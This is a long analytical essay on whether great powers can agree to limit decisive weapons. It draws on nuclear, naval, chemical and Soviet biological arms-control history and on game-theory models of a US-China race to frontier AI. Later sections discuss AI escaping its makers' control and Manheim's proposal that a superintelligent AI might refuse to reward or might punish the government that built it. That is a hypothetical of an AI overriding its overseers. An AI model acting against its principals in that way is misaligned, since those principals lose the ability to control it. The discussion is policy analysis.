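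Most of those weapons had added very little to either country's security. In the late 1960s the Pentagon estimated how much of Soviet industry an American attack would destroy.

| One-megaton warheads reaching Soviet targets | Share of Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 72% |
| 400 | 76% |
| 800 | 77% |

Using 800 warheads instead of 400 would have destroyed only another 1% of Soviet industry. Once each side was sure that a few hundred of its warheads would survive any surprise attack, it could give up thousands and still deter the other. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues do not count the treaties as counterexamples. The superpowers gave up surplus weapons, and the nuclear weapons they kept were the best substitute for them as a deterrent.

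It also explains why cheating was a smaller worry than in 1946. New START, the last of the treaties, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. If Russia had secretly deployed another 155, it would have had a 10% numerical advantage, but the United States could still have destroyed Russia.

Two other treaties seem to go further. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against incoming missiles, because each side feared that the other's defences might make its own missiles useless. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the defences of the time would not have worked well enough to change the balance, and that the United States left the treaty once they began to look workable. That is true, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, and in those 30 years neither country built a defence of its whole territory.

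In 1987 the superpowers also agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they scrapped 2,692 of them in four years. Submarines, bombers and longer-range missiles could still reach the same targets, so this case fits the claim that great powers give up weapons when they have substitutes. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.

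New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, but according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the pandemic stopped them in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of Western support for Ukraine, although it promised to respect the limits.

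Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not accept and wanted a new treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). When reporters asked about an informal six-month extension, the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Both countries had agreed that month to begin talks soon. But in late September the Kremlin complained that the talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

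China has about 620 warheads, three times as many as in 2020. It refuses to accept limits while the United States and Russia have so many more. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the agreement's language modest and suggests starting with advance notice of missile tests.

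It also raises the possibility that all three could voluntarily promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay under 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China might therefore accept, but only because it would not have to give anything up.

### Battleships between the wars

Battleships were the main measure of naval power in 1921, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all building more. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships in service or under construction. He then named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap in return.

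The three countries, together with France and Italy, signed a treaty the following February. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

All three had good reasons to stop. Britain was deeply in debt after the First World War, the US Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in most of the western Pacific. Without such bases, the American and British fleets would have struggled to fight near Japan.

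Battleships had only partial substitutes. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build them until a second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. Aircraft carriers would replace the battleship within 20 years, but few admirals expected this in 1922. The case is therefore a serious challenge to Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument. Their best answer is that the treaty's members limited the number and size of a weapon they already had, and that each kept a powerful fleet.

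The limits lasted until the members' aims changed. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its navy came to see the ratio as an insult and an obstacle to expansion. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the treaty's maximum size, which took four years to finish. Other countries could respond in that time, so a government that kept to the treaty did not risk sudden defeat.

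### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the most successful ban on a whole class of weapons. Members may not make, store or use chemical weapons and must destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts its membership at 193 countries. Eight of them together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors monitored the destruction. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023.

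These were real weapons in enormous quantities, but the major powers had already lost much of their interest in them. The US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had helped write Soviet strategy, told American interviewers after the Cold War that nuclear weapons had made chemical ones secondary. He said the Soviet Union still matched the American stock because it could not concede superiority to the United States. In a case like this, each side will readily give up its weapons if the other does.

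Since then, governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons mainly in civil wars and assassination attempts, where nuclear weapons are no substitute. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but later used sarin and chlorine against rebel-held towns. Britain concluded that Russian agents tried to murder a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies.

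### The Soviet Union's secret smallpox

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or storing germs as weapons, but provides for no inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments signed it anyway because they did not regard a violation as a critical threat to their security. British analysts had concluded that germ weapons would add almost nothing to nuclear deterrence. President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it.

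Some Soviet officials drew the same conclusion. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most of the defence ministry's leaders came to see nuclear weapons as far superior to biological ones. The biological programme was small and unproductive by the late 1960s, and the military command considered closing it. But sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger one. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 while this expansion was under way.

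One reason for the decision was that it could bring money to Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up in the new field of genetic engineering and thought the military was the most likely source of funds. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but that one weapon would get full support. The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for their history of the programme thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone else to win it support.

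The new programme became the largest of its kind in history. Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical agency, was at its centre. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a network of more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, with over $1 billion of funding in the late 1980s. Ken Alibek had been the agency's second-in-command before emigrating to the United States in 1992. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Soviet work on germ weapons lasted 65 years, compared with 27 for the American programme (Chas Bartolome, *Biopreparat*, 2022).

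The Soviet government hid this work behind a large civilian industry. Making vaccines and antibiotics requires laboratories and fermentation tanks, so this equipment did not look suspicious from outside. Alibek, an army colonel, never wore a uniform and carried a second set of identity papers describing him as a civilian. The programme was more secret than even nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union could admit to having nuclear weapons without admitting that it had broken a treaty. Managers at Biopreparat did not know how the army planned to use what they made.

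The secret almost came out in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States was suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant. The Soviet army moved production to Kazakhstan. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russia now denies it again and still keeps three military laboratories closed to outsiders.

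Soviet officials justified the programme by claiming that the Americans were cheating too. The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all remembered compulsory KGB briefings on a secret American programme, and many Soviet officers probably believed it existed. In August 1972, Soviet visitors toured the former American germ-warfare centre, which was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that they had seen too little. The convention had no inspections, so the United States had no accepted way to prove it had stopped.

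American intelligence fed the Soviets false information suggesting that the United States was still making germ weapons after 1969. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, this may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the American deceivers had been too clever.

But a sincere fear of American cheating is only part of the explanation. Zilinskas judges that the heads of Soviet intelligence probably had good evidence that the American programme had ended. They may not have passed it on, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces get money. The scientists and generals who wanted the Soviet programme had good reason not to check too carefully whether the Americans were cheating.

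The Soviet Union had smallpox weapons well before the convention. Alibek dates the first factory to 1947. In 1959, a year after Soviet officials proposed worldwide eradication, a traveller from India brought smallpox to Moscow and infected 46 people. The Soviet Union later sent doctors to India to help fight the disease at its source. By Alibek's account, KGB officers went with them and brought back an especially dangerous strain, which became the army's main smallpox weapon. In the 1970s, the army was under orders to keep 20 tons of it in stock.

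The weapon probably also killed Soviet citizens. In 1971, when the worldwide campaign was well advanced, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. The army tested germ weapons on an island in that sea. The Associated Press article *Research suggests smallpox killed three in 1971 Russia* reports that the American researcher Alan Zelicoff argued from long-secret Soviet documents that the virus had drifted from a test to a passing ship. In *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, experts who reviewed the evidence found the timing of the first case consistent with his explanation.

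Eradicating smallpox made it more valuable as a weapon. Suppose one person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. If 90% of people are immune, each case leads to only 0.5 new ones on average, and an outbreak soon dies out. After countries stop vaccinating, more children grow up without protection and older people's immunity fades. Once only 40% of people are immune, each case leads to three new ones on average. In May 1980, with smallpox gone, the WHO recommended an end to routine vaccination. Soon afterwards, according to Alibek, the Soviet five-year plan for 1981–85 included smallpox on a list of weapons to improve.

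The Soviet Union could therefore cooperate on eradicating smallpox while cheating on the weapons treaty, because the incentives were different. Eradication spared it the cost of guarding against imported cases, but each country that stopped vaccinating gave it more reason to keep its stock of the virus as a weapon. Keeping that stock in a guarded freezer did not prevent it from benefiting from eradication.

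It is much less clear that the weapon would have been useful in a war. Some of the former Soviet scientists thought the army meant to use germs against Americans who survived a nuclear attack, but none had seen the plans. Alibek writes that by the 1970s the Soviet Union could deliver germs by intercontinental missile, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that it never perfected warheads for this. They also found that Soviet leaders seemed unsure how or when they would use such weapons.

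The United States gave up its germ weapons because it thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, but the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme even though it also had nuclear weapons. If the scientists were right about the Soviet plans, the germs were meant to kill people who survived nuclear strikes. Having a substitute may make it easier for a government to give up a weapon, but it does not ensure that the government will.

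### Does the claim hold?

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that no group of major powers has stopped developing a powerful weapon that nothing else could replace, and as worded, the claim holds. Germ weapons fit the claim, and not only in hindsight, because British and Soviet officials had described nuclear weapons as superior before the Biological Weapons Convention existed.

But "substitute" is a broad term. Emery-Xu and colleagues can count another weapon, an ally's protection or a spare stock of the same weapon as a substitute, and almost every government that gives something up has one of these. Their argument about the ABM Treaty also depends partly on knowing that the missile defences of the 1970s worked badly. It would be fairer to judge the case by what governments believed when they signed, and both superpowers were worried enough about future defences to agree to a treaty limiting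 them.

The end of nuclear test explosions is a better counterexample than most, because it restricts development itself. The Soviet Union carried out its last acknowledged test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The United States gave up little, since it had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could use computer simulations instead. China had carried out only 45 and had more to learn from further tests. In February 2026, American officials accused China of testing in secret, so even this example may be weaker than it looks.

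South Africa gave up more than any of these countries. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled all of them by 1991 and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But South Africa was not a major power, and the war on its borders, which had helped to justify the bombs, was ending.

The claim also rests on very few attempts. Almost no military technology is both extremely powerful and impossible to replace, and governments have rarely discussed giving one up. The main cases are the negotiations of 1946 and the Reykjavik summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons but could not agree on limits for testing missile defences in space. Even if each attempt had a 30% chance of success, both would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The lack of a precedent is a reason to expect difficulty, but weak evidence that such an agreement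 is impossible.

The naval treaties are the strongest counterexample to the claim that states give up only weapons they value little. Britain, the United States and Japan all thought battleships were vital. But a battleship's value depended on how many the other side had, so Britain and the United States could both scrap ships and remain equal. One extra 35,000-ton battleship would have increased either fleet by about 7% and would have been very hard to hide. The first nuclear bomb was different because a country with one could threaten a country with none. A limit on frontier AI would be more like the naval treaties than the Baruch Plan if one hidden system gave its owner only a small advantage, not enough to win.

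## Why is cooperation harder when one defector could win outright?

If Japan had secretly started an oversized battleship in the 1920s, Britain and the United States would have had years to build an answer to it. A country that secretly built a far more capable AI system might leave its rivals no time to answer at all. Written out in steps, the argument that this makes cooperation on AI much harder is:

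1. States keep agreements because the others can punish a defector later.
2. A decisive strategic advantage would take away the others' power to punish.
3. Each state would then be more tempted to defect, and more afraid that another state will.
4. Agreements like those that worked for CFCs or battleships would therefore not hold for the most advanced AI.

### Agreements that depend on punishment

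Some agreements don't depend on punishment. Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that political scientists in the 1980s already expected states to agree on a telecommunications standard, or resist a common threat, more easily than they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument about punishment therefore applies only where a country gains by cheating while the others comply, as it probably would under a limit on how powerful an AI system may be.

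Countries that could gain by cheating may still keep their word if they have to deal with each other repeatedly, as in the Great Lakes example. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simple strategy won: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, points out that this strategy is stable only if retaliation is prompt. If the players meet only once, they have no future dealings to consider, and each does best by defecting.

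A decisive strategic advantage could turn a repeated game into something close to a single round. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, with fishing. A country that overfishes catches less each year, so it gains less and less by cheating, and its neighbours can see the damage and retaliate. A lead in AI doesn't run out, and it may grow. The essay also counts climate change among the problems that get easier with time, which seems too optimistic given the record of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

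Still, a country that defects can't be sure of winning. Its rivals may notice and catch up during its *breakout time*, the time it needs to get from its first violation to an advantage that others cannot undo. The project may also fail. So the useful question is how likely a defection is to be decisive.

### What a chance of victory does to the sums

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit their AI systems. Using invented numbers, each country gets 3 points per round if both comply, 1 if neither does, and 5 if it cheats while the other complies. If either country cheats, the other never cooperates again.

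Countries care less about later rounds than about the present one. Let w be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one. A country that cheats gets 2 more now (5 − 3) and 2 less in every later round (3 − 1). The later rounds together count for w/(1 − w) times as much as the present one, so cheating brings no net gain if w/(1 − w) is at least 1, which means w is at least 0.5. The general formula gives the same answer: (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

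With w = 0.9, the later rounds together count nine times as much as the present one. Complying forever is worth 3 + 27 = 30 and cheating is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so both countries comply.

Now suppose that cheating has a probability q of being decisive. A cheat that wins outright gets 5 in every later round as well, because nobody can punish it. Its later rounds are then worth 45 instead of 9. On average, cheating is worth

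5 + 45q + 9(1 − q) = 14 + 36q.

Complying is still worth 30. Cheating becomes the better choice once q exceeds 16/36, or about 0.44.

For other weights, the condition for cooperation is w(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. The weight is multiplied by 1 − q because the victim can still punish the defector only in that fraction of cases. A chance of outright victory therefore has the same effect on a country's choice as caring less about the future.

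| Weight on the next round (w) | Cooperation holds if q is no more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 |

No amount of patience raises the limit above 0.5, because a patient country gives more weight to a permanent victory as well as to years of punishment. If it barely discounts the future, complying yields 3 per round and cheating yields an average of 5q + (1 − q), so cheating is better whenever q is above 0.5. Fearon gives another reason not to rely on patience. Countries that expect to live with an agreement for a long time have more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

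These limits also depend on how much the winner gets. If outright victory were worth 20 per round instead of 5, then with w = 0.9 a 10% chance of it would be enough to make cheating the better choice. The example may also exaggerate how bad a failed defection would be, because it assumes that both countries then get 1 per round forever. If they raced instead, and each had an even chance of ending up with 5 per round or nothing, each would expect 2.5 per round, and cheating would be the better choice once q passed 0.11.

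Nobody knows the real payoffs, so none of these thresholds is a forecast. But the less likely it is that anyone will be able to punish a defector, the less the threat of punishment deters defection.

### Fear and temptation

The calculation assumes that each country expects the other to comply, so it covers only the temptation to defect. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) distinguishes a state's gain from exploiting others from its loss if others exploit it. He thought that this potential loss did most to drive the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

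Even a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone might race to build AI for the same reason. In the earlier example of two countries eliminating a disease, if cooperating alone gave a country a payoff of −20, it would need to be more than 95% confident that the other would cooperate before doing so itself.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, finds that making defeat worse never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A country that fears losing needs more assurance that its rival will hold back, but it still prefers mutual restraint to cheating. Inspections may therefore reassure a country that is only afraid of losing, but a country that wants to win would still prefer to cheat, even though inspections may catch it.

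Fear can also narrow the options a government considers. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. He favoured building because he thought that wasting a lot of money if both built was better than letting Russia build alone. He never considered the case in which neither country built.

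American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The United States won that race in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon three years later. The American lead was not decisive, though this doesn't prove a Soviet lead would have been harmless.

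According to Jervis, agreement is easiest when a state loses little if others cheat but a lot if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thinks such situations are more common in economic affairs than in security. The European Union could tolerate American steel tariffs while it prepared its own, but a country hit by a surprise attack may not be able to respond. Lipson also observed in 1984 that the superpowers' growing fear of a first strike was making cooperation on strategic weapons harder just when they needed it most.

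Trusting a rival's current leaders is also not enough because, as Jervis notes, governments cannot bind their successors, who may want different things. Even if China believed that the current American president would use a decisive advantage kindly, it would still have to worry about every later president.

### Why a partner's gain can be a loss

A decisive advantage is also relevant to a debate about *relative gains*, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. In the late 1980s, the realist political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more. His opponents thought states mostly cared about their own gains and that cooperation was therefore easier than realists believed.

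Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement to the constraints states face rather than their preferences. Suppose China always cares only about its own welfare. If a deal would give the United States 6 and China 4, and each would get 3 without it, China should accept. But if the United States could later use its lead to take 3 from China, China would end up with 1 and should refuse. If the United States would lose too much by using its lead that way, China can accept.

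Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If the world has only two countries and each gains 3 from a deal, neither gets ahead of the other. In a world of ten countries, the same deal puts both 3 ahead of the other eight. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal offered a further proof that his main result did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

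Cooperation on frontier AI is hard on either view. Two countries are well ahead of the rest, and each fears that the other could turn a lead into power over it. A shared safety technique might benefit both countries and still seem a bad deal to the one that would benefit less. Powell's account implies that this concern should fade if a lead in AI turned out to be hard to convert into power over the other country, even if the two governments disliked each other as much as ever.

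### Schelling on a world without nuclear weapons

Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for applying game theory to conflict, thought that complete nuclear disarmament could be more dangerous than keeping a few weapons. He raised the problem in 1962 and returned to it when abolition became popular again after 2007. Schelling (2009) pointed out in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that governments would still know how to make bombs after dismantling them. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. India, having already built some, might need a few weeks or less. Schelling compared this to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could raise one within a day.

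Inspectors might not be able to prevent this. Schelling thought enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. In what he called "a nervous world", each former nuclear power would have to assume in a serious crisis that the others were rearming. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' facilities or demand their surrender, so each would plan to strike first.

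He had described the same danger in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), he wrote that the worst confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow. His example was the mobilisation of 1914, when armies depended on railway timetables that were dangerous to interrupt. On this view, a failed AI agreement might both restart a race and give the country that was behind a reason to attack before the leader finished.

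Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, disagreed with Schelling. He argued that a handful of nuclear bombs can destroy cities but not defeat armies, and that governments would never have disarmed unless they had accepted this. In his view, they would also have agreed in advance to use conventional forces to respond swiftly to any violation. He thought only the United States and Russia could really hide the necessary material.

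Governments might not stay so calm in a war they were losing, whatever they had believed when they disarmed. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed. But an agreed military response could well deter a country from building a few bombs, since its neighbours' armies could still fight. Bollfrass was in effect arguing that q would be small. He did not explain how disarmament could last if the first few bombs were decisive.

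### The same argument about superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in discussions of AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, the leading project would probably finish before any other got close, whereas if this took decades, several projects would probably advance together. He also noted that a state with a decisive advantage might not use it to take over the world, and that the United States had not tried to do so with its nuclear monopoly.

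Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to treaties in 2024. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, he called hopes for a treaty on safety "fanciful". He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". In his view, arms control would be extremely unstable, especially in the early period around superintelligence, because breakout would be too easy. Each side would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to.

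Aschenbrenner made this argument about a tight race, in which q really could be large for both sides. He also cited the disappointing record of climate treaties, which he thought addressed a much easier problem. That record is weaker support, because Kyoto's main problem was free riding, and no country could have gained control over the others by emitting more.

The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in the same essay, argues that nuclear deterrence worked because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so each side can keep enough to retaliate. With AGI, according to Ash, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that kept a promise not to build AGI would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated.

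This goes too far. A country could keep its chips and engineers ready to restart work quickly, as Schelling expected former nuclear powers to do. It might still have nuclear weapons, unless its rival's AI could disable them. But governments will act on what they believe, and *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that claims about a permanent victory can drive a race even if they are false. If American and Chinese leaders both think that q is 0.6, an agreement between them may fail even if the true figure is 0.1.

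### Making a defection less likely to succeed

One response is to slow the breakout. Suppose the other parties have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret AI project and stopping or matching it. A project that needs six months has a 53% chance of succeeding (0.9⁶), which is above the 44% needed to make cheating worthwhile in the earlier example. If it needs a year, its chance falls to 28%, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. Governments could lengthen the breakout by limiting the number of chips any one project can use, or try to raise the monthly chance of catching it.

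Jervis recommends inspections for similar reasons. He also recommends small steps, which were hard to find in 1946. Small steps help less if one of them could be decisive, because a country could keep its word for years and cheat only at the step that would let it win.

Another response is to make sure the victim can still retaliate. Around 1960 some American analysts thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles from attack, since it would then have less reason to fire them early. The United States would give up some of its ability to threaten the Soviet Union in return for a lower risk that the Soviet Union would attack out of fear.

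*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models states that accumulate weapons and can also use them. Two evenly matched states may keep arming until neither could gain enough of an advantage from a sudden buildup to make attacking worthwhile. Suppose a country can secretly build ten weapons before its rival responds. If both start with none, it has ten and its rival has none, but if both start with 100, its lead is only 10%.

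Schelling thought that countries in a disarmed world might use the same logic in a crisis. They could make a "rearmament agreement" to all build small deterrent forces, under the same inspections that had been checking their disarmament. An AI treaty might likewise be more stable if it let both powers keep strong systems of equal ability than if it left both with none. But unlike a stockpile of bombs, a slightly better AI system might speed up the work on its successor, so a 10% lead could grow. And if strong systems could escape human control, letting everyone keep them would also be dangerous.

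Both approaches work by reducing q. If a defection would probably still be decisive after governments had taken both, they would not save the agreement.

### Taking away the reward for winning

Sharing the gains can help even when q is large. In the earlier example, if both countries got 4 per round from complying instead of 3, complying would be worth 40, and cheating would be worthwhile only if q were above 0.72. If each got 5, as much as a winner gets, cheating would not be worthwhile even if victory were certain.

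A country that is about to win would struggle to make a believable promise to share the benefits. Aschenbrenner suggested that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise to leave it alone. China might have to accept, but it couldn't punish the United States for breaking the promise later. A share that each country already controls would be worth more than a promise. For instance, the two could develop the most advanced systems in a joint laboratory and keep working copies in both countries. But that would also teach each partner most of what it needed to abandon the arrangement and try to win alone. Sharing also wouldn't satisfy a government that wants dominance for its own sake, because two governments can divide money and medicines but cannot each dominate the other.

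Governments could also agree in advance to punish any defector. Sanctions or military force would have to come before the defector wins, so this again works only if the breakout is slow. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the future AI itself enforce the agreement. Countries and companies would publicly declare that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. A superintelligent system that shared ordinary human values would learn of this declaration, probably from its training data, and might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or even punish them.

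Manheim's proposal could work even if every defection were decisive. In the earlier example with q = 1, cheating is worth 5 now and 45 later. Let m be the probability that the cheat's AI turns against it and takes away the later gains. Cheating is then worth 5 + 45(1 − m), which is less than the 30 from complying if m is more than about 44%.

But m might be very small. A government that cheats in secret also chooses how to train its system, and would surely try to make it loyal. Manheim admits that such an AI might not care about other people's agreements, but argues that building one would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. That argument is unlikely to persuade a government that equates loyalty with trustworthiness. The two sides might also disagree about who cheated first. Soviet officers justified their germ weapons by pointing to a secret American programme that no longer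 existed. An AI trained on one government's version of events might punish the wrong country. Manheim claims only that the declaration would make the most dangerous choices at least marginally less attractive, not that it would be enough to ensure safety.

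## Does a danger shared by all make agreement easier?

Manheim's proposal depends on a superintelligent AI turning against a government that cheated to build it. Many researchers fear that such a system could escape its makers' control even if nobody had cheated. The winner of a race to build one might then be harmed along with the losers, so a government might prefer not to build one as long as its rival didn't either.

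Some invented figures show how much risk this would take. As in the earlier example, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and a decisive win is worth 5. But now suppose that the winner loses control of its AI with probability d, and that the disaster is worth −20. Winning the race is then worth

5(1 − d) − 20d = 5 − 25d,

which is less than 3 when d is above 0.08. A government that puts d at 0.02 expects 4.5 from winning, so it still races. A government that puts d at 0.1 expects only 2.5, so it would rather both sides held back.

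Even the more worried government needs to trust its rival. Suppose that both governments put d at 0.1, that racing is worth 2.5 whatever the other does, and that being beaten is worth 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is an assurance game. If China holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to the United States, which is more than 2.5 only when p is above 83%. Fear of disaster has removed the temptation to exploit a partner, but each country still fears that the other will exploit it.

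### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build AGI are also reasons not to race. They grant their opponents two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

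An advantage of that kind requires a leap in ability too sudden for other countries to match, and a way to neutralise nuclear weapons so that the victims cannot retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race on these terms would create three dangers.

One danger is war. If an American project would soon leave China defenceless, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or missiles. The United States could escape this danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the United States could not count on winning.

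The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. Control would be hardest during a sudden leap in ability, and a race leaves less time to prepare for one.

Even an AI system that stayed under control could endanger democracy. The people who controlled it would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, and a rushed, secret project would give the public little say.

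A country would have to avoid all three dangers to really win. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding them all (0.8³). Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected their rivals to.

The argument is strongest on war, because a government that believes in a decisive advantage must expect its rival to believe in it too. It is weaker on loss of control. Katzke and Futerman show that losing control would be terrible but take no position on how likely it is. In the example above, a government that puts d at 0.02 would hold back only if it valued the disaster at less than −95. The danger to democracy may not deter leaders at all, since they might be the ones who gain power.

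In November 2026, Martin and Kelly published two essays on the website Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the next day, adds that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

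The case needs both parts. Reliable audits might raise a government's confidence in its rival from, say, 50% to more than the 83% it needs in the earlier example.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model for RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The result depends on four inputs:

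- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival speeds up. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them speeds up.

If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance to 1 − x, so its expected gain, before counting the danger, is

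(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this gain is greater than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they face an assurance game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from speeding up alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows one country's payoffs for a small danger and a larger one.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| It speeds up alone | 7 | 5 |
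| Its rival speeds up alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both speed up | 5 | 3 |

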